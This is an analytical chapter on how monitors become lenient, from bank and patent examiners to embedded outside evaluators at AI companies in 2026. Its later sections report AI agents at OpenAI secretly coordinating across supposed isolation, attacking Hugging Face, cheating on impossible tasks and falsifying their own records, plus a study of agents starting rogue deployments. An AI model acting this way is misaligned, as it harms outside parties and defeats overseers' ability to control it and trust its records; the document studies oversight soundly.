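To test whether a monitor is lenient, researchers need to know what a different monitor would have found at the same place. American banking allows an unusually good comparison because state and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule the banks cannot choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses these alternations to compare state and federal ratings of the same banks.

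Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners reversed some of the downgrades in their next examinations. State leniency was associated with more bank failures and poorer repayment of government aid, so it probably did not come from knowing the banks better. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state officials were seeking jobs at the banks. State examiners gave more weight to local economic conditions, and some of their agencies had fewer resources.

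A state examiner who spares a weak bank because the county needs its loans may be doing what the state government wants. In that case the state and the Fed disagree about how to treat the bank, and the examiner need not be captured. The leniency still matters to the Fed, because Aiken and Williams told its staff to rely as far as possible on state examiners' conclusions in the years when the state does the examination.

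The evidence on careers is stronger at the US patent office, where many of the examiners who decide whether inventions deserve patents later join the law firms that file the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. The leniency was greatest when firms were hiring, and the resulting patents were of lower quality, as measured by citations from later patents. These findings suggest that examiners were not simply favoring firms whose work they respected. Much of the leniency also went to other firms that might have hired the examiner, which is consistent with examiners keeping several job options open but would not be explained by a secret deal with one firm.

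*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found a different pattern among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. It followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Those who later left for private law firms had not generally been softer on the companies they sued. If anything they had been tougher, as they would be if they wanted to display their skill. There were some signs of softness in parts of the sample, particularly among lawyers in Washington.

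The two results are consistent if future employers value different things. A firm that files patent applications gains from an examiner who grants them, while a law firm that defends companies wants someone who wins cases and knows how the SEC builds them. Banks may resemble law firms in this respect. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more people left bank regulators for private jobs in periods of heavy enforcement, which is when banks most need staff who understand the rules.

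An overseer can also limit the temptation by law. Since December 2005, senior bank examiners in the United States have had to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. The ban would make Tom's plan less convenient, but he could still try to impress a bank he doesn't examine.

### China's embedded inspectors

The Chinese Communist Party has tried to cut its monitors' dependence on the organisations they watch. Its Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates corruption and other breaches of party discipline, posts inspectors inside ministries and other central bodies. For a long time the host ministries paid these inspectors, shared command over them and influenced their promotions. They also put some chief inspectors in charge of ordinary departments, so those chiefs were partly monitoring their own work. *The Party Discipline Inspection in China* (Gong,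 2008) describes the wider dilemma of inspectors who depend on the party leaders they are supposed to supervise.

From 2013 the central commission took more control of the inspectors. A ministry's chief inspector now answers to the commission, which has the leading role in choosing chief inspectors. The chief inspector may no longer manage the ministry's other business. By late 2015 the commission had 47 offices covering 139 central bodies. More than half of the offices covered several bodies each, so their inspectors were not assigned to just one ministry.

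The separation remained incomplete. An office's running costs got their own line, but it was still in the host's budget. Chief inspectors also kept a seat in the host's leadership group, where they could hear about decisions early but had to get on with the people making them.

The reform's effect is hard to measure. Researchers have mostly described the new rules, and the reform coincided with Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, which produced more investigations across the whole government. An increase in cases from embedded offices could come from the inspectors' new independence or from the campaign's pressure on everybody. The reform also made the inspectors more dependent on the central commission, so it offers little protection if the commission's own leaders want a case dropped.

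### Capture or learning?

As Maria got to know the bank, she stopped objecting when the traders exceeded their limits. She may have absorbed the traders' attitudes, or she may have learned that the limits were badly designed. An outsider cannot tell these explanations apart, because in both cases the monitor raises fewer objections every year.

A monitor's agreement with the monitored system does not by itself show capture. If a monitor who came to share a manager's view always counted as captured, overseers would have to prefer ignorant monitors. The blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (Kwak, 2013) describes distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology" as the hard part. An official who always favoured light regulation did not get that view from the bankers she meets.

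As a monitor learns how a bank works, she should drop some concerns and add others, because she comes to understand risks that a newcomer would miss. If she has only dropped concerns after four years there, that is one sign of possible capture, and the overseer should find out why she has added none.

The overseer can also test the monitor's reasons for dropping objections. Suppose Maria objected to 20 practices in her first year and objects to eight now. Her overseer gives an examiner from another city the 12 objections she dropped, with her written reasons and the evidence. If he accepts her reasons in 11 cases, she has probably learned something. If he accepts four, she may be too close to the bank, or he may not understand it. She should then be able to name facts that he has overlooked. If those facts persuade someone who has never met the traders, that is a good sign of learning. The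 overseer has grounds for concern if her case rests on the traders being sensible people.

Outcomes are the best test of monitoring when there are enough of them to compare. Agarwal and colleagues could compare leniency with later bank failures because they had thousands of banks. An overseer with one bank or reactor may wait decades for a disaster, and a year without one proves very little. Near misses and small losses happen sooner, but someone there has to record them.

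Even a second opinion doesn't help when the whole profession shares the mistake. Before the corrosion at Davis-Besse, the nuclear industry and the NRC both assumed that someone would notice a leak in time, so another inspector would probably have drawn the same conclusion from the rusty deposits. To catch a shared mistake, the overseer needs a reviewer from another field, who will ask questions that the experts find naive.

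### What rotation gains and costs

An article in The Conversation argues that regulators and bankers have to stay close to share expertise, which makes some cultural capture almost unavoidable. Rotation is the usual compromise between closeness and distance.

The best evidence that rotation works comes from a bank in Argentina, where loan officers monitored borrowers and reported on how likely each was to repay. The bank routinely reassigned borrowers to new officers. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) found that when officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Officers' careers suffered less if they reported a bad loan themselves than if a successor exposed it.

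The improvement therefore began before anybody moved, because the officers knew that someone else would soon be looking at the same borrower. An overseer who wants this benefit should announce the handover date in advance and give the successor a reason to report what she finds. If the successor expects her own successor to be forgiving, she may prefer to leave old problems alone.

Rotating monitors may also limit how familiar they become with the people they monitor. Short and colleagues found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when members of the team had visited before. This is consistent with auditors becoming more lenient, although factories may also have improved between visits.

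Limiting how long monitors stay at a site reduces their knowledge of it, and the loss grows quickly as postings get shorter. A monitor who needs a year to learn a site spends a tenth of a ten-year posting learning and a third of a three-year one. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more common in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and no more common after long service. Inexperience may not be the whole explanation, because companies with something to hide may be more likely to change auditors. The NRC let resident inspectors stay longer partly because of this loss of knowledge and partly because it had trouble filling posts.

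Rotation also addresses only some of the motives. It can break Grace's dependence on particular traders and make Maria less attached to one bank's way of thinking, but it does little about Tom, who can look for a job at whichever bank he is sent to. If new examiners learn deference from colleagues within three weeks, they will take it with them to every posting.

When two or more monitors share a site, an overseer can preserve much of their knowledge of it by rotating them at different times. One monitor then always knows the site, and the newcomer can ask why nobody worries about the limits any more. She may absorb old attitudes along with facts from her predecessor's notes, so it would help her to write down her own concerns before reading them.

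## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators began working inside AI companies only in 2026, and most have agreed to stay for weeks or months, so rotating them is not yet a concern.

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Other admissions of AI agents misbehaving followed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in an essay that Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.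 The signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Amodei said the evaluators would check that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods are aligned, meaning that the models act as their developers intend.

### The agreements

Anthropic let in evaluators from METR in October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that builds tools for examining what happens inside them. Apollo Research and Transluce describe their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

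The table compares the four agreements that most resemble independent monitoring. Several concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and pay | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no company money | OpenAI chose METR, on the same basis | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff; it pays no fee but covers computing and equipment |
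| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | First phase covers one training run | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Code, data, training results and intermediate versions of agreed models | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and selected alignment tests |
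| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI's general terms mention discussions with the researchers responsible | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
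| Veto | None | None, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | None over conclusions, but limits on using what staff say | No published results on unreleased models |
| Who gets the report | The public | The public | The public, in two reports | The public, and in full a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Two other agreements are closer to consultancy. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and try to make them misbehave. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. Work of this kind can make models safer, but an overseer learns little from a report written mainly for the monitored company's staff.

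Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Reuters reported that evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Starting a new evaluator on a small task is sensible, but it means that Anthropic will read SecureBio's review of its work just before deciding whether to give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

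The companies had asked for more control than they got. Earlier in the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted a large say over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. In November 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had set out terms under which outside testers could publish only after the company reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy.

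### Less than an employee's access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

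METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than METR wanted. In October it proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour across a company, and it asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. A second assessment, of the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

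According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first of the jobs Amodei described. A model can behave well in every test that Transluce examines even if OpenAI breaks a promise about, for example, how long it tests a model before using it internally.

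Apollo and OpenAI already disagree about scope. Apollo's four questions are whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, thought OpenAI was limiting the assignment to "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, Von Arx's group, said Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer.

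Suppose a model used inside OpenAI worked against its developers on three days last year, and Apollo can read the records for a tenth of all days, picked at random. Apollo's chance of missing all three days is 0.9³, or about 73%. If it reports that it found no subversion, the report is true but is weak evidence about the year as a whole. OpenAI also chooses the models and periods, so the sample need not be random.

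OpenAI has some good reasons for moving slowly. It told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its staff fear that outsiders could carry secrets to rivals. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a METR researcher could unintentionally pass an idea from one company to the other. That is a reason to keep model architecture off limits, or to assign different METR staff to each company, but it is not a reason for OpenAI to choose which of its employees Apollo may interview.

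UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or creates a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot easily check this, because a damaging document may also contain trade secrets. Apollo's main protection is the right to describe the limits on its work publicly, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

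### Five conditions and a checklist

On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of twelve organisations whose members include METR and Transluce. The signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
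2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing them, and evaluators need funding that will survive such conclusions.
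5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting these conditions. OpenAI admits several organisations, as one condition requires, but it falls short of the last condition and part of the third because of its restrictions on interviews and unreleased models.

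The letter refers to a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which the forum wrote for outside evaluations of all kinds. Evaluators fill in a checklist that covers, among other things, whether the company had organisational or financial control over the evaluator and whether any of the evaluator's staff worked for the company at the same time. Evaluators have used it for published work since May, and Transluce will use it to document its time at OpenAI. The checklist makes evaluations easier to compare and missing answers easier to notice, but it can't make a company grant better terms.

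*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with 47 co-authors, examines how much confidence different kinds of audit can justify. It is the founding framework of AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously and can detect attempts to deceive them. The framework recommends the lowest level as a baseline and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

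OpenAI's pilots resemble the lowest level, since they are short and cover agreed systems. METR's work at Anthropic is more continuous. Neither arrangement would reliably catch a company that set out to mislead its evaluators. To look for deception, an evaluator would need to compare managers' statements with raw records and private accounts from staff, and OpenAI's terms restrict access to both.

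Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, doubts that anyone can audit much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she explains that companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could check, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A company may report good scores on alignment tests because its training taught the model to pass them. If she is right, the most valuable thing evaluators can produce for now is evidence that other researchers can argue about. Redactions would then do more harm than in an established field like accounting, where readers can accept an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices because accountants broadly agree on how to judge them.

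### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, doubts that the forum's members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he objects that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for the groups that inspect those companies. People involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1 in response. He read its 19 pages and listed what its checklist would miss in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

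The checklist's clearest gap is that it asks only whether staff work for the company at the time of the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman found that one of METR's evaluators had been in job talks with Anthropic while assessing it. He cites the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist asked. But disclosure does not remove the temptation to favor a possible employer. American patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them, and to others that might have. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The forum could easily copy that rule, and it could also bar anyone in job talks with a company from assessing it.

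The standard also covers control by the company under evaluation but does not forbid control by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the arrangement. Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Neither tie proves that Goodfire's findings will be biased, and bias would do little harm as long as Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers. Bias would matter more if a regulator began to rely on Goodfire's reports.

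Donors are a harder case. METR is funded by donations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could lose money through a bad report, and AEF-1 does not require donors to reveal such stakes. But the threat is weaker than the one Gujarat's auditors faced, because they knew that a bad report on a factory could lose them that factory as a client. An evaluator with many donors can survive losing one. Having many donors gives less protection if they share an outlook, as Maria and the traders did. That outlook need not favour the companies. Many of the charities that Bak-Coleman describes exist because their founders fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so they might as easily favour alarming reports.

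He expects people to reply that some of the billionaires have given their stakes to charity and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the public must also be able to believe that an evaluator is independent. METR's own policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Listing donors' stakes would let readers apply that test themselves.

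His objection about future access is the most serious, because disclosure cannot solve the problem. An evaluator who hopes to come back has a reason not to annoy the company, even if none of its staff want a job there. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027, and SecureBio hopes to move up a tier. Paying evaluators from donations does not help, because they still need the company to give them access. The remedy would be to make access hard to withdraw, for example by agreeing on a fixed term of two or three years that the company cannot end early without publishing its reasons. METR is in a stronger position than a small organisation, because expelling the best-known evaluator in the field would draw a lot of attention to Anthropic.

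### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in.

The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust, said its investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he had communicated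 with it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Balesni later wrote that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI that week over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had publicly promised employee-like access, and that none of them had a good answer. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of leaving AI companies to police themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers to speak out, so he approaches the case with a settled view.

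Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policy. A company that lets evaluators in still has secrets to protect, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. But even if OpenAI was justified, other employees now have to guess which conversations are safe. An engineer who thinks a candid talk with an evaluator carries a 5% risk of dismissal gains nothing personally from it, and may keep quiet about something OpenAI would have let her share.

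OpenAI could make staff less afraid of talking to evaluators by writing down what they may not say and promising that nothing else they say can count against them. Its terms for Apollo instead bar Apollo from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but it also means that OpenAI learns at least the substance of what its employees have said, and in a small team it might guess who said it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

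The forum's open letter does not protect employees in this position, since its condition on retaliation covers only evaluators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover what they tell outside evaluators. Congress dealt with a similar problem at Boeing in 2020, when it made it illegal for aircraft manufacturers to stop the engineers who certify their aircraft from talking to the FAA.

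### Who can order a remedy?

METR publishes its reports on Anthropic. Readers can stop buying the company's products, and some write laws or newspaper articles, but none can order Anthropic to retrain a model.

Some readers of published findings have more power than others. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, so investors may ask about a damaging finding, and the company has to be careful that its statements to them are accurate. State officials can also sue, as California did in November when it sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to change its practices, and it can appoint a monitor who reports to the judge. Publication helps state officials learn what to investigate, but it works slowly, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

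For part of its work, Transluce has an overseer that can act on its findings. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. Transluce takes disputes over access and redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and the committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee itself, which gives it something close to a direct channel.

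The committee's members are directors of the foundation that controls OpenAI, so they may share some of the company's interests. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the committee acts on what Transluce reports. That matters most for unreleased models, since Transluce cannot publish results about them. Companies use such models internally for months, and the worst failures may happen then. If Transluce tells the committee that an unreleased model deceives its testers and the committee does nothing, nobody outside will know to object. Transluce could protect itself without revealing secrets by announcing how many concerns it raised with the committee and how many the committee resolved.

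Gyges thinks that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also points to METR's own disclosures that some of its staff are close to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. He notes that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. He wrote in September, before METR and Anthropic announced terms that address some of his worries about publication. Anthropic has given up its veto over reports, but it could still end the arrangement before the next one, so the terms do not address his point about authority.

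### Are evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Anthropic repeated the comparison when it let METR in. In their daily work, both kinds of monitor have desks in the building, read internal reports, question staff and are likely to depend on what people volunteer. The temptations that Maria, Tom, Grace and Daniel felt at their bank could also affect a METR researcher at Anthropic.

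METR's legal position differs from a bank examiner's. A bank cannot refuse an examiner or end an examination because it dislikes the result. Some American banks have switched charters to get a different supervisor, but no bank can do without one. Bank examiners work for an authority that can issue warnings, restrict the bank's business and help to close it. Anthropic chose METR, which has no such authority behind it. In this respect METR is more like a corporate monitor at a company that has no settlement to comply with.

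Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, and six people with employee-like access would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A nuclear plant has only two resident inspectors, so six is not obviously too few, but those inspectors have support from specialists in regional offices and check a mature technology against written rules. METR's six have to work out what to measure before they can measure it, and Anthropic's models change every few months. John Strand, who runs another security firm, welcomed the arrangement in the same article as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

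Outside evaluators have an advantage over bank supervisors, whose findings are mostly confidential. METR can publish its conclusions, describe the limits on its access and dispute a redaction in public. Other researchers can then criticise METR, which puts some of the pressure on it that would otherwise have to come from an honest overseer. This works only if the redactions leave enough evidence for others to check.

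### The law

The agreements of 2026 rest almost entirely on promises, so what the law requires matters most when a company changes its mind.

The California Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors. An earlier draft would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the Act. A company could therefore comply by stating that it uses no outside assessors, but would risk breaking the Act if it overstated how much freedom it gives evaluators.

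The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, expects developers of the most capable models to bring in outside evaluators in many cases. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A company could call it appropriate to give an evaluator complete access to a model for two days, or months with a version that still has its safety training. Charnock and colleagues also find that outside evaluators often get too little access to the model, too little information about it and too little time, and they propose a common scale for describing each kind of access.

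The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do the work, and the developer has to provide access. If the experts find a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it or to withdraw the model from the European market. Experts working under this power would report to an overseer that chose them and can act on their findings. They would still need the developer's help to understand what they were looking at, and the Commission would have to recruit them from the same small group of people who now work with the companies.

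## How evaluators' findings were shaped

Evaluators who work by agreement with a company have no legal power like the Commission's, and METR has described how this affected several of its reports in 2026. A company can influence a finding before it is written by limiting the questions evaluators can ask, their days on site or the records they see. Once there is a draft, the company can comment on it, remove confidential passages and, under some agreements, block its publication. Most of the evidence about these stages comes from METR, which has reasons to present its work favourably, so its admissions deserve more weight than its assurances.

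### Four companies and a silent exit

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

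Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and in response METR made only minor edits to correct facts or add information.

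In a footnote, METR warned that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another one started and left.

A company's right to leave silently could affect the findings even if no company used it. Suppose one blunt sentence in a private report would raise the chance of a company leaving from 5% to 30%. If METR included the sentence, it would risk losing everything it had learned at that company. Announcing the participants at the start would make a departure visible, so leaving would have some consequences for the company.

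METR also set a high bar for contesting redactions, mentioning one only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

Leaving out weak and marginal claims is normal practice, but it distorts a report if only the unfavourable claims are held to that standard. Suppose an evaluator has ten favourable claims and ten unfavourable ones, and half of each are well supported. If she applies the same standard to both, she prints five of each. If she is strict only about the unfavourable ones, she prints ten favourable claims and five unfavourable ones, and the company looks better than it should. METR describes this practice only for unfavourable claims,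 though that does not prove it was more lenient with favourable ones.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. This probably made it easier for rivals to take part together, but an overseer deciding which company to investigate first would want to know which was worst. Bank examiners used horizontal reviews to make similar comparisons.

In its defence, METR says that it stands by its conclusions and that the companies gave it more access and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. One reader commented beneath the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

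### The Hugging Face inquiry

METR had less control over its next large investigation, into the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the work.

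OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems on the start date, and that the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the end date. Hugging Face's account and the agents' records supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the agreed scope. For the first eleven days, the investigators saw only one agent's record and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

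The agreed scope also left out the agents' unauthorised message boards during training, which went back to May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned remedies.

The day before the two sides agreed on the terms, METR published a list of questions that such an inquiry should answer. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI inquiry closely resembled questions on that list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The inquiry did not cover whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

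OpenAI's question was reasonable, and the answer was yes, because many of the tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But an inquiry that examines the test and not the training will find more fault with the test. The omitted questions also matter more for predicting the next incident.

#### How the evidence arrived

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. After they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the agents' message board, which had 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were and had barely had time to read the messages.

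OpenAI invited them back. Before returning, they asked for a much broader set of records but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the broader set, explaining that reconstructing all those records would take substantially longer.

On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion that it already knew about, a method that tends to miss activity that leaves other signs.

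OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could inspect, and invited them back for 15 and 16 August. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

The investigators learned only on this last visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. A report written after the two planned days would have missed this, and its findings would have been captured even if the investigators and OpenAI's staff had all been honest.

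OpenAI deserves credit for twice extending an inquiry that was making it look worse. The investigators also deserve credit for using one set of records to check another, instead of simply asking whether the transcripts were complete.

#### Drafts, tone and future invitations

OpenAI sent the investigators comments on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. It could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Readers cannot judge from the final version alone how much the tone changed.

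The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they had known their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The evaluators' concern was partly for the public, since softer reports can sometimes tell it more in total. Suppose that ten companies will each have a serious incident, and that after a blunt report on the first one, six of them would let investigators in. If a softer report conveyed only 80% as much but persuaded nine companies, the public would learn as much as from 7.2 blunt reports instead of six. But the same reasoning can justify too much softening. Reports that conveyed 60% as much would be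 worth no more than six blunt ones, even if all ten companies agreed. An evaluator cannot measure any of these numbers, and softening also protects its own access. A law requiring companies to admit investigators would remove most of the dilemma.
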